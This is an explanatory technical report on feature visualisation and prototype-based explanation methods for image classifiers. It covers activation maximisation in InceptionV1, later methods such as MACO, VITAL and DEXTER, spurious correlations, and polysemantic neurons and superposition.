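# Feature visualisation and prototype-based explanation tools for image classifiers

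## What image classifiers compute and what explanation tools show

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "goldfish", "flute" or "academic gown". Most classifiers today are neural networks. Engineers show the network many photographs labelled by people, and an optimisation procedure adjusts millions of internal numbers until the network's labels mostly match the human ones. The result often works very well, but its makers never specified which properties of a picture should count, and the label alone doesn't reveal which ones the network uses. Feature visualisation and prototype-based tools are meant to show these properties. Some synthesise an image that strongly activates a chosen part of the network, some select or learn typical examples, and some show which classes or concepts the network mixes together.

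### From pixels to a label

An image classifier receives a colour photograph as a grid of numbers. InceptionV1, a network that a mostly Google team entered in a 2014 competition, takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes its 22 layers. A layer is a stage of computation that turns the numbers from the previous stage into new ones. The first layer turns the picture into 64 maps of 112 by 112 numbers. Later the maps become smaller and more numerous, until there are 1,024 maps of 7 by 7. The network then averages each map down to one number, and a last layer turns those 1,024 numbers into 1,000 scores, one for each class.

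A layer is made up of units. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, note that researchers use the word "unit" both for a single neuron, which outputs one number, and for a channel of a convolutional layer, which outputs a whole map. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a learned weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and replaces any negative result with zero. The output for a given picture is the unit's activation. If the activation is high for pictures that share a property, such as fur, that property is the unit's feature. A feature can also belong to a direction in a layer, which is a fixed weighted mix of many units' activations.

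The final layer computes weighted sums too, without cutting off the negative ones. Its output for a class is that class's logit:

logit of class *k* = *w*ₖ₁*a*₁ + *w*ₖ₂*a*₂ + … + *b*ₖ

Here the *a*'s are the activations in the layer below, the *w*'s are the class's weights and *b* is its bias. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities add up to one.

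A toy classifier, with invented numbers throughout, has three classes and no biases (all are zero). Its next-to-last layer has three units, which respond to draped cloth, faces and flat square caps. The input is a photograph of someone wearing a mortarboard, the square graduation cap, but no gown. The activations are 0 for cloth, 2 for face and 2 for cap.

| Class | Weight on cloth | Weight on face | Weight on cap | Logit | Probability |
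|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic gown | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 25.9% |
| Mortarboard | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 70.5% |
| Flute | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 3.5% |

The classifier's answer is right, but the face nearly made it wrong. With the same cap lying on a table, the face activation drops to zero and the probability of "academic gown" falls to about 5%. With a face activation of 3.5, the gown's logit reaches 4.5 and the classifier labels the image "academic gown" even though it contains no gown, because it recognises gowns partly by faces. In *Prototype Generation*, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) found signs of the same dependence in a real network. The rest of this section uses the cap and gown example.

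In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert treat a class's logit as the evidence for that class, and its probability as the likelihood of the class given the evidence for all classes. If the mortarboard's logit in the table fell from 4 to 0, the gown's probability would rise from 26% to 84%, even though the gown's own logit had not changed. A tool that synthesises an image by increasing a class's probability can therefore succeed by lowering the logits of other classes. Olah and colleagues got better-looking images by increasing logits instead, but they note that this may only be because softmax makes the optimisation harder.

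### The usual test subjects

Much of the evidence on these tools comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from the web, and in particular from the part used in its annual recognition challenge. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), this part has 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds, with 1,281,167 photographs for training, 50,000 for validation (choosing between versions of a model) and 100,000 for the final test. The organisers searched for each class name and its synonyms on several image search engines, in several languages, and paid online workers to check that each picture matched its class. They used the same procedure for all three sets. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) still calls ImageNet's validation set the most widely used large-scale benchmark for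 image classification.

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each channel applies one small filter at every position of the picture, and a curve detector works the same way in the top left corner as in the middle. InceptionV1 runs filters of different sizes side by side and stacks their outputs. ResNet, from Microsoft, is also convolutional, but adds connections that skip over a few layers, so that a block with input *x* computes a function *F*(*x*) and passes on *F*(*x*) + *x*. This made much deeper networks trainable. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), He, Zhang and colleagues report that without these connections, a 34-layer network made slightly more errors than an 18-layer one (28.5% against 27.9%). Adding them cut the 34-layer network's error rate to 25.0%. ResNet versions range from 18 to 152 layers and are named for their depth, as in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50.

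Vision transformers lack most of this built-in geometry. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a design that cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. A 224×224-pixel picture gives 196 patches of 16×16 pixels. Self-attention then lets each patch's vector draw on all the others, so an activation at one patch can depend on the whole picture from the first layer on, whereas a unit in an early convolutional layer depends on a small neighbourhood of pixels. The network has to learn spatial relations from data, and it needs a lot of data to do so. When trained on ImageNet alone, transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size. They matched or beat the ResNets only with 14 million to 300 million training images.

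InceptionV1 is now a weak classifier. Its top answer is correct for about 69% of ImageNet's validation images, as measured in *Don't trust your eyes*, while the best transformer of 2020 reached 88.55%. Researchers probably still test on it because so much about it is already documented. For example, *Feature Visualization* came with synthesised images for all of InceptionV1's channels, which later work can use for comparison.

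### Explaining one prediction, or the whole model

The most familiar explanation of a classifier is the heat map, also called a saliency map, which scores every pixel in one image by how much it contributed to one prediction. LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM all work this way, and researchers call such methods local, or attribution, methods. This report covers global explanations, which try to describe what the model has learned overall. *Fill in the Blanks* (Deelaka, Wickremasinghe and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with handwritten digits. A heat map marks the pixels that made a model classify one particular digit as a three, but it doesn't show what the model treats as a three in general.

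Suppose a developer runs a heat map on one graduation photograph and it highlights the face. The developer learns that the face mattered in that photograph. To learn whether faces generally matter, the developer would need many more photographs, including unusual ones, such as caps and faces without gowns. A global tool can start from the model alone. It synthesises an image that maximises the gown logit, and if a face appears in it, the developer has a reason to investigate without having to collect those photographs. Tagade and Rumbelow's main argument for such tools is that they can expose a failure even if no test image contains it. The drawback is that the network may process a synthesised image quite differently from a photograph.

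### Three kinds of prototype and two kinds of entanglement

"Prototype" has at least three meanings in this literature. A class prototype is a synthesised image that maximises the logit of one class under constraints meant to keep it natural. Tagade and Rumbelow's definition adds that it should produce activations inside the network similar to those from natural images. They warn that optimising without any constraint produces images with a high logit but no recognisable trace of the class.

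An example prototype is a real image that a person or algorithm has chosen from a dataset as typical of a class, of the dataset, or of what activates a unit. The simplest method is to run the whole dataset through the network and keep the images with the highest activations. These images are natural, but they also contain things that may have nothing to do with the activation. If the top images for a unit all show graduates on lawns, a viewer cannot tell from them whether the unit responds to gowns, faces or grass.

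A part prototype is a vector inside the classifier that the network learns during training and compares with parts of each new image. People see it displayed as a patch cut from a training photograph. Nauta (2023), in *PIP-Net*, calls such components "prototypical parts" and presents them as an alternative to reverse-engineering a black box after the fact. A gown classifier might contain one prototype showing part of a sleeve and another showing part of a chin, and its score for "academic gown" would depend on how well the new picture matches each. The other two kinds of prototype describe a classifier without being part of it, so deleting them would not change its predictions.

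"Entanglement" also has two meanings. It can mean that a single unit responds to several kinds of thing. *Feature Visualization* shows a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. Such neurons are usually called polysemantic. Sparse autoencoders, second networks that rewrite a layer's activations in a larger dictionary of directions, are designed to solve this problem. Entanglement can also mean that two output classes share features, as "cat" and "dog" share fur. Leap Labs, the company behind *Prototype Generation*, uses the term this way in its documentation and treats unexpected sharing as a warning that the classifier is likely to confuse the classes.

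Entangled classes and neurons that respond to several things can each occur without the other. In the toy classifier, every unit responds to exactly one thing, yet "academic gown" and "mortarboard" are entangled because both give weight to the cap. A later layer could also combine a cat-and-car neuron with other units so that the classifier never confuses the cat and car classes. Still, the two problems are somewhat linked. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Spurious Features Everywhere* that a ResNet-50 has only 2,048 neurons in its next-to-last layer for 1,000 classes, and that earlier work had labelled some of these neurons as features of several classes whose images look quite different.

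### Spurious correlations, and why test accuracy can miss them

A spurious correlation is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. For example, grass predicts the label "cow", and a classifier that has learned to rely on grass can fail to recognise a cow on a beach. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes spurious concepts as predictive but not causally necessary.

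Using context can be reasonable, since people do it too and a face is weak evidence for a gown. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore call a cue "harmful" only if it triggers the label when the object itself is absent. Their standard example is the hummingbird. A bird feeder is visible in 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird training pictures, and part of one in another 15%. This was enough for four different classifiers to label feeders without any hummingbird as "hummingbird", including feeders with bees on them, although "bee" is a class of its own. A classifier can also associate a cue with only one of two classes that share it. Jets of water occur with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats in the training set, and classifiers label many fountains as fireboats.

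The usual safeguard is to test the classifier on pictures it has not seen. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how this fails by training a network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When they broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned position and ignored shape. At least three rules fit the original data equally well, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), so no test set with the same regularities could have shown which one the network had learned.

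ImageNet's test pictures came from the same searches as its training pictures, so the two sets are likely to share the same patterns. If most pictures of gowns on the web also show faces, most gown pictures in both sets will too, and a classifier that relies on faces to recognise gowns will lose little accuracy on the test set.

Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) measured in *SpurBreast* how large the gap between validation and test accuracy can get. The task was to decide whether a slice of a breast MRI scan contains a tumour. In the training and validation data, all slices with tumours came from 1.5 tesla scanners and all slices without tumours came from 3 tesla scanners. The test set, from 150 randomly chosen patients, had no such pattern. A ResNet-50 scored 99% on validation and 52% on the test. A vision transformer scored 99% and 55%, so the newer architecture gave hardly any protection.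 When trained on 400 randomly chosen patients with no planted cue, the ResNet-50 scored 75% and 77%. The scanner split was as extreme as possible, while real biases are usually partial. Test accuracy stayed above 70% when the team instead tied the label to ethnicity or to the type of surgery.

The scanner result also suggests a limit of explanation tools that work by showing people pictures. These tools depend on somebody recognising the cue, but Won and colleagues could not tell the two scanners' images apart by eye, so there may be nothing to recognise. The tools are better suited to cues that people can recognise, such as faces, feeders and water jets.

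Larger models still have this problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 spurious correlations for testing models that take images and text. Many involve objects that tend to appear together, as when a model reports that someone walking with ski poles is skiing.

### What to ask of each tool

Three questions apply to every tool and experiment in the following sections. One is whether the tool reflects how the model treats real images. A face in a synthesised image of a gown is evidence of how the network treats graduation photographs only if those photographs activate it in a similar way. *Don't trust your eyes* argues that synthesised images mostly fail this test.

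Another question is whether people learn something true from the image. An image may be faithful to the network and still mislead, because the viewer sees a face where the network responds to skin texture, or takes one striking picture as a full explanation. The best check is to have people predict what the model will do with new pictures and count how often they are right.

The last question is whether users can act on what they have learned. A developer who correctly concludes that the classifier relies on faces still has to choose between collecting different photographs, altering the network and leaving it alone, and then check whether the classifier now correctly labels a graduate wearing a cap but no gown.

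## Synthesising images that activate a unit: feature visualisation in InceptionV1

Unlike training, feature visualisation keeps the network's weights fixed and optimises an image until one chosen unit is as active as the procedure can make it. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), calls this activation maximisation and traces it to a 2009 technical report from Montreal.

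### Climbing the gradient

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a target, such as one channel in a middle layer or the logit for "academic gown".
2. Fill a picture with random noise.
3. Run the picture through the network and compute the gradient of the target's activation with respect to the pixels. The gradient has one entry per pixel value, which tells how fast the activation would rise if that value increased.
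4. Change every pixel value slightly in the direction its gradient entry indicates.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the activation stops rising much.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, the Montreal report, wrote the objective as

**x\*** = arg max *a*(**x**), subject to ‖**x**‖ = *ρ*

Here **x** is the list of all pixel values, *a*(**x**) is the unit's activation, ‖**x**‖ is the length of the list (the square root of the sum of its squares) and *ρ* is a fixed number. Without a limit on length, the activation could often grow forever just because the pixel values did. The update rule is

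**x** ← **x** + *η*∇*a*(**x**), followed by rescaling **x** to length *ρ*

where ∇*a*(**x**) is the gradient and *η* is the step size.

For example, suppose a unit with two inputs computes *a* = 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂, and the input vector may have a length of at most 1. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. Starting from (1, 0), where the activation is 3, a step with *η* = 0.1 leads to (1.3, 0.4), which is rescaled to about (0.96, 0.29). The activation is now 4.04. Two more steps raise it to 4.56 and 4.80, and the process converges to (0.6, 0.8), where the activation is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. No other allowed input gives a higher activation, because (0.6, 0.8) has the maximum length and points in the same direction as the weights. For a linear unit, the image that activates it most is therefore a scaled copy of its weights, as Erhan and colleagues pointed out for the first layer of a network.

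There is no such guarantee for higher layers, because their activations are complicated functions of the pixels and could have many separate peaks. Different starting noise might therefore lead to different pictures. Erhan and colleagues tested this on small networks trained on handwritten digits or on 12×12 patches of natural photographs. They started from nine random pictures per unit and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern.

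### Why deep networks yield noise

On a large classifier trained on photographs, the same procedure mostly produces noise. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues describe images full of fine, meaningless patterns to which the network responds strongly. Long optimisation tends to reveal some of what the unit really detects, but the noise still dominates.

Part of the reason is the number of pixels. InceptionV1 takes 150,528 numbers as input. Suppose, for illustration, that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and that every entry of the gradient is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every pixel value by 0.01 in whichever direction helps raises the activation by about 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 15, as long as the gradient stays roughly the same. The change would be too small to notice. The objective has no term that rewards a recognisable ear over thousands of scattered changes like these, and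 the scattered changes are easier to find. Adversarial examples, which are pictures altered almost invisibly to make a classifier mislabel them, exploit the same sensitivity.

The network's architecture also contributes to the noise. Some layers shrink their maps by moving a filter two pixels at a time or by pooling neighbouring values. When the gradient passes back through such a layer, some pixels receive more of it than their neighbours, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. Olah and colleagues think this is an important part of the explanation but say they don't fully understand the noise.

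### The remedies and what they assume

Olah and colleagues arrange the remedies by how strongly they restrict the picture. The range runs from no restriction, which produces adversarial noise, to a procedure that can only pick real photographs from a dataset. The methods in between make the picture more legible by adding an assumption from outside the network about what pictures look like.

The simplest remedy is to penalise fine detail. *SALVE* (2025), which visualises features found by a sparse autoencoder, still uses a typical objective of this kind:

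maximise *a*(**x**) − *λ*₁‖**x**‖² − *λ*₂TV(**x**)

The first penalty discourages extreme pixel values. TV stands for total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has only 1, so the penalty favours smooth areas. Blurring the picture after every step has a similar effect. Both methods can remove edges along with noise, since edges are also fine detail. If a unit responds to pinstripes, a strong penalty may erase the stripes from its picture. Some researchers therefore replaced the blur with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but preserves edges.

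Random transformations shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each optimisation step, so a pattern that depends on an exact arrangement of pixels is not consistently reinforced. This assumes that the unit still responds after such small changes, which is plausible for a fur detector but less so for a unit tuned to stripes at one exact angle.

Another remedy is to optimise in different coordinates. A Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of waves, or striped gratings of different widths and orientations. In photographs, the broad waves carry most of the energy. Olah and colleagues therefore optimised the strengths of the waves instead of the pixels, and scaled them so that a step of a given size changes broad waves more than narrow ones. They also used the correlations between colours in the training set to decorrelate the colour channels. In symbols, the picture is **x**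 = *F*⁻¹(**w** ⊙ **z**), where **z** holds the adjustable wave coefficients, **w** amplifies the broad, low-frequency waves, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and *F*⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels.

This change of coordinates, called preconditioning, affects which peak of the objective the optimisation climbs and how fast, but it doesn't move the peaks themselves. Olah and colleagues could not tell which of the two effects matters more. Ordinary optimisation kept improving for as long as they ran it, so it might eventually catch up, but preconditioning also reduced the noise when they used no other remedy. The full 2017 method combined preconditioning with transformations over 2,560 steps. Each step shifted the picture by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

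Generative priors influence the image the most. A second network, trained to produce realistic pictures, turns a short code into an image, and the procedure optimises the code. The results look almost like photographs, but a viewer can't tell which details come from the classifier. If the generator was trained mostly on pictures of gowns worn by people, it may add a face above every gown, even if the classifier does not use faces. Deelaka and colleagues also object that the generator is itself a deep network that nobody has explained.

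The diversity term addresses a different problem. A single picture may show only one of the things that activate a unit. Olah and colleagues therefore optimised several pictures at once and added a reward for making them different. For each picture *p* they computed a Gram matrix *G*ₚ, whose entry for channels *i* and *j* multiplies the two channels' activations at every position and adds up the products. This records which features occur together, regardless of where. The diversity term is

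*D* = −Σ cos(*G*ₚ, *G*_q), summed over all pairs of different pictures *p* and *q*

where the cosine is 1 if two matrices are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations*, developed a similar method to find out which changes to an image a unit ignores.

Diverse visualisations corrected a wrong reading of one InceptionV1 channel. The ordinary visualisation showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the channel detected the top of a dog's head. Some of the diverse images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so fur texture seemed a better guess. Real photographs that activated the channel supported this guess, including one of a spoon with a dog-like colour and texture. But rewarding differences between the images can introduce unrelated details, and Olah and colleagues give eyes as an example.

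Researchers also choose among these remedies, and tune their settings, by looking at the results. An essay on the website Explainable Intelligent Systems, also titled *Feature Visualization*, points out that they don't specify the procedure in advance, and that they keep a change only if it makes the pictures more intelligible. A clear picture is therefore weak evidence that the network uses clear concepts, since researchers would have kept tuning if the pictures had been unclear.

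### From class images to a tour of InceptionV1

Erhan and colleagues had worked with networks that learned without labels. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman's *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied optimisation to convolutional classifiers and generated an image to represent a whole class. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), Yosinski and colleagues combined several new restrictions, called regularisers, and released a tool for visualising the features of each layer.

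The method became famous through art. *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (18 June 2015), presented what soon became known as DeepDream. DeepDream maximises the sum of squared activations across an entire layer, which strengthens whatever the layer already detects. It starts from a photograph instead of noise and turns landscapes into hallucinatory scenes. Google released the code two weeks later. DeepDream also introduced random shifts and optimisation at several image sizes, which later feature visualisation adopted.

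*Feature Visualization* returned to individual units in 2017, and its best-known result is a tour through the layers of InceptionV1. Most of its images maximise a whole channel, so the preferred pattern can appear anywhere in the picture. The authors sum up the progression in five stages:

| Stage | Where in InceptionV1 |
|---|---|
| Edges | First convolutional layer |
| Textures | Block mixed3a |
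| Patterns | Block mixed4a |
| Parts | Blocks mixed4b and mixed4c |
| Objects | Blocks mixed4d and mixed4e |

The progression makes sense because each layer can combine only what earlier layers have computed. But the stages summarise selected pictures, and the authors did not measure how many channels fit each description. The fur detector, for example, is in mixed4a among the "patterns", and so is a channel for curves. Further up, in mixed5a, one channel responds to several kinds of ball. Some channels fit no stage because they respond to a mixture of things, like the neuron in mixed4e that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

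Feature visualisation can also visualise directions that combine several units. Adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron gave a black-and-white mosaic. Random directions often looked meaningful too, but less often than single neurons did. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) announced Lucid, a free software library that made such images easy to produce. Geirhos and colleagues later tested whether the network processes these synthesised images as it processes photographs, which the earlier work had not established.

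### Deeper networks and MACO

The 2017 recipe worked well on InceptionV1, but *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reports that it fails on modern architectures however many random transformations one adds. To find out why, Fel and colleagues used the recipe to synthesise ten images for each ImageNet class from a vision transformer, and compared the average strength of each frequency with that in real ImageNet photographs. The synthesised images had far more energy in the high frequencies. Images from older networks such as VGG did not show this excess. Fel and colleagues think this is probably because amplifying the low frequencies no longer helps when a network is very deep, since the high frequencies eventually get through anyway.

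Their method, MACO, removes the high frequencies' room to grow. Each wave in a picture has a magnitude, which is the contrast between its light and dark bands, and a phase, which is where the bands lie. An edge appears where the bands of many waves line up. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a set of natural images, such as ImageNet, and optimises only the phases:

**x** = *F*⁻¹(**r**e^{i**φ**}), with **r** fixed and **φ** chosen to maximise *a*(**x**)

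The optimisation can move the stripes but cannot make the fine ones stronger. Fel and colleagues fixed the magnitudes because experiments on human vision had shown that people recognise objects mainly by phase. With this constraint, the method uses only two transformations, random crops and added noise, instead of the dozen or so in the older recipe. It also averages the gradients over the whole run to identify which areas of the picture mattered most, and makes the rest transparent.

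To evaluate MACO, Fel and colleagues synthesised 500 class images for each of three networks. MACO's images were closer to real photographs of the class, judging by activations in the networks' intermediate layers. The improvement was small on FID, a standard measure that compares the statistics of a set of synthesised images with those of real ones. On the ResNet, FID fell only from 318 to 313 (lower is better). MACO's advantage was clearest when the images were shown to six other classifiers. These recognised 82% to 97% of MACO's images for the ResNet, against 20% to 64% for the 2017 recipe. For the vision transformer, they recognised 48% to 84% of MACO's images and 25% to 62% of the 2017 recipe's. MACO also helped people predict what activates a unit, in a study with 174 participants.

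When Fel and colleagues removed the crops and the noise, the average logit on a transformer more than doubled, from about 5 to nearly 12, but the images became less natural on both measures. So MACO shows an image that activates the network strongly among those its constraints allow, not necessarily the one that maximises the logit.

Fixing the magnitudes also assumes that one average spectrum suits every image, although a flute against a bare wall and a dog in long grass have very different amounts of fine detail. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing a spurious feature might require an image that departs from the natural spectrum. They add that a realistic image does not necessarily explain the network well.

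### Later methods and how their makers judged them

The older methods are still in use. *Probing the Probes* applied the 2017 recipe to directions that stand for concepts such as "pool table". *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) used MACO to visualise the neurons that contribute to a prediction. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues showed people MACO images of features from six vision transformers. But each image came with nine real photographs and their heat maps, so the results don't measure how much the synthesised image contributed.

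*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimises a picture to produce a similar spread of activations to real reference images in several layers, rather than to maximise activations. The references can be, for example, random photographs of the target class. The method compares sorted values, moving the picture's largest activation towards the reference's largest, and so on down to the smallest. If a channel's activations are 5, 1 and 3 for the synthesised picture and 2, 8 and 4 for a reference, the targets are 8, 2 and 4. This discourages patterns that repeat all over the picture, because they would cause too many high activations.

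Görgün and colleagues checked whether the network under study assigned each image to the intended class. They repeated the check with CLIP, a separate model trained to match pictures with text. The table gives the percentage of images that each model assigned to the intended class. DeepInversion is an earlier method that also uses activation statistics but doesn't work on vision transformers.

| Method | ResNet-50 itself | CLIP, ResNet-50 images | ViT-L-16 itself | CLIP, ViT-L-16 images |
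|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 Fourier recipe | 21.3 | 6.7 | 25.3 | 1.7 |
| MACO | 29.4 | 12.9 | 44.3 | 3.9 |
| DeepInversion | 100.0 | 29.9 | – | – |
| VITAL | 99.9 | 66.6 | 99.8 | 68.2 |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1 | – | 64.8 |

VITAL's lead is very large, and a study with 58 people also favoured it. But its images would be expected to resemble photographs of the class, because the method optimises them to match the activations that such photographs produce in the network. If nearly all the reference photographs of gowns include faces, a face may appear in the image whether or not it affects the gown logit. For units inside the network, VITAL reduces this risk by weighting activations by their estimated relevance to the unit, but its main class images use no such weights. The CLIP results therefore show that the images are recognisable, but not that they reveal what the classifier relies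 on.

MACO's scores in this test are also hard to reconcile with its earlier ones. In the 2023 test, six unrelated classifiers recognised most of its ResNet images, while in this one the ResNet itself recognised 29%. The two teams used different versions of the network and different image sizes, so small choices in the set-up probably affect the scores a lot.

Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, have revived the use of generative priors. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) optimises a written prompt for the image generator Stable Diffusion. A language model fills the blanks in a sentence, Stable Diffusion draws the result, and the gradient of the classifier's response is used to adjust the choice of words. To visualise a class, the method maximises its probability rather than its logit, which Olah and colleagues had suggested can be reasonable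 with a strong generative prior. An advantage of this method is that people can read the optimised words directly.

Carnemolla and colleagues tested DEXTER on 30 ImageNet classes, generating 100 images for each and scoring how reliably they activated the class. DEXTER averaged 75, against 40 for DiffExplainer, an earlier diffusion-based method, but prompting Stable Diffusion with just the class name scored 65. For the 15 classes chosen for features that belong to the object, the class name did almost as well as DEXTER's optimised prompt (86 against 88). DEXTER's advantage came mainly from the 15 classes chosen for spurious features, which are the cases where a developer would want such a tool. On these it scored 63 and the class name 43, with wide variation between classes.

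Carnemolla and colleagues also checked whether the other models distort the result. When they started the optimisation with a misleading word, such as "lion" for the tiger class, it still recovered features of the right class. Adding the most prominent visual cue from each of DEXTER's written explanations to the prompt raised the classifier's activation. This is decent evidence that the named cues matter, but weaker evidence about everything else in the pictures, because Stable Diffusion also draws things the prompt doesn't mention.

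In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) applied the method to Stable Diffusion itself. They optimised the compressed code that the model works on to activate either single channels or features from a sparse autoencoder. The channels produced animal fragments or noise. Some of the autoencoder's features produced clear human figures, and one produced coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right. Real images that activated this feature shared the diagonal but no object, so a viewer could easily have missed the pattern without the synthesised image.

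The method depends heavily on its starting image, which comes from the same model with the target feature artificially strengthened. Without one, Szokalski and Modrzejewski got only noise on every channel they tried. But the starting images were mostly plain grey-blue or beige, so the figures can't simply have come from them. The researchers judged all results by eye because, they say, the field has no accepted measure of interpretability. Where one setting gave mixed results, they reported the better version for each feature. The diagonal feature reached an activation of 10.6 in the synthesised image, about three times the maximum of 3 to 4 they had observed when the model was generating ordinary pictures.

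## Neurons that respond to unrelated things: from the cat-and-car neuron to the 2026 re-examination

Neuron 55 in InceptionV1's block mixed4e responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Feature Visualization* showed pictures of such a neuron in 2017, and *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made it the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. *Zoom In* concluded that the neuron responds to cats' whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than to a subtle feature they all share. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* likewise interprets these features as unrelated and attached to the neuron by chance.

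Neurons like this make feature visualisation risky, because viewers can easily mistake a picture of one thing that activates a unit for a full account of the unit. They also make it hard to follow a prediction through the network neuron by neuron. Neuron 55's activity alone doesn't distinguish a photograph of a cat from one of a car, either for a later layer or for a researcher. In October 2026, however, Cammarata, who had helped make the example famous, withdrew it. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers had misread the neuron and much else in InceptionV1.

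### How researchers detect mixed neurons

Suppose a unit's activation has two separate peaks, 5.0 for a cat face and 4.8 for a car front. One run of the optimisation finds one of them. Ten runs from different noise may produce a few cars, but a researcher who keeps only the highest-scoring picture will always keep the cat, even though the car scores only 4% lower.

The diversity term from the 2017 recipe can bring out the car. With two pictures and a weight *λ* on diversity, the procedure maximises

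*a*(**x**₁) + *a*(**x**₂) − *λ* cos(*G*₁, *G*₂)

If the cosine is 0.9 for two cat pictures and 0.2 for a cat and a car, two cats score 10 − 0.9*λ* and the mixed pair scores 9.8 − 0.2*λ*, so the mixed pair scores higher once *λ* exceeds about 0.29. Weak peaks are much harder to find. If the unit has a third peak at 2.0, equally unlike the other two, three pictures will show all three peaks only when *λ* exceeds about 4.3. At that weight, an irrelevant detail that lowers one cosine by 0.1 raises the score as much as 0.43 of extra activation would, so the pictures may start to differ in ways unrelated to the unit.

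Real photographs can be used to check a visualisation, but a short list of top images, like a single visualisation, may show only one of the things a neuron responds to. If the dataset has many more cats than cars, the nine photographs with the highest activations may all show cats. Researchers therefore take a longer list and cluster it. *Disentangling Neuron Representations* (O'Mahony, 2023) used agglomerative clustering, which starts with every image in its own cluster and keeps merging the two closest clusters. A tree diagram records the distance at which each merge happens, and cutting the tree at a chosen distance gives the final clusters. Each cluster gives a concept vector, a direction in the layer that represents one of the things the neuron responds to. One neuron's top images split into peacocks and vans, and another's into toilet rolls and the faces of one breed of dog. A third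 neuron, which responded to dark backgrounds, gave a single cluster.

The number of clusters depends on the distance at which one cuts. For another of O'Mahony's neurons, cutting at 15 gives three clusters, while cutting anywhere between about 16 and 28 gives two. Clustering can also split what most people would call one concept. Photographs of bell peppers, for example, separate into groups such as single red peppers on white backgrounds, green peppers on the plant, and peppers on cutting boards.

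PURE, a method from 2024, clusters the images that activate a neuron by how much each unit in the layer below contributed to the activation. It calculates these contributions by working backwards from the neuron. In the invented example below, a neuron adds up four lower units, each with a weight of 1.

| Photograph | Whiskers | Fur | Headlights | Bumper | Neuron's activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
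| Cat | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.8 |

The neuron's output is nearly the same for both photographs, but the contributions to it don't overlap. PURE would replace the neuron with two virtual ones, one keeping the connections to whiskers and fur and the other those to headlights and bumpers. In ResNets trained on ImageNet, PURE separated mixed neurons better than clustering by activations did, as measured by CLIP scores of the resulting feature visualisations. A related approach makes the split permanent by restructuring the network's weights.

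Tracing can also show whether seemingly unrelated images activate a neuron through a shared feature, which matters for the later dispute. If both photographs had activated the neuron through the same lower unit, such as one that responds to converging lines, the contributions would have been nearly identical. "Cat and car" would then have been a poor description of a neuron that responded to one feature present in both.

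### The superposition hypothesis

The usual explanation for mixed neurons has been that networks need to represent more features than they have neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, such a network represents each feature as its own direction in a layer, and these directions overlap slightly. This works as long as few features are present at the same time.

A tiny example has two neurons, A and B, and three things to represent. A cat activates only A, a flute activates only B, and a car activates both, all with strength 1. Three units in the next layer can recover the three objects:

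cat = max(0, *A* − *B*)
flute = max(0, *B* − *A*)
car = max(0, *A* + *B* − 1)

For a photograph with one object, exactly one of these units outputs 1 and the others output 0. Neuron A is a cat-and-car neuron, yet the network never confuses cats with cars. The arrangement fails for a photograph of a cat next to a flute, because both neurons are active and the next layer outputs only "car". If such photographs are rare, the network gains a third feature with few errors.

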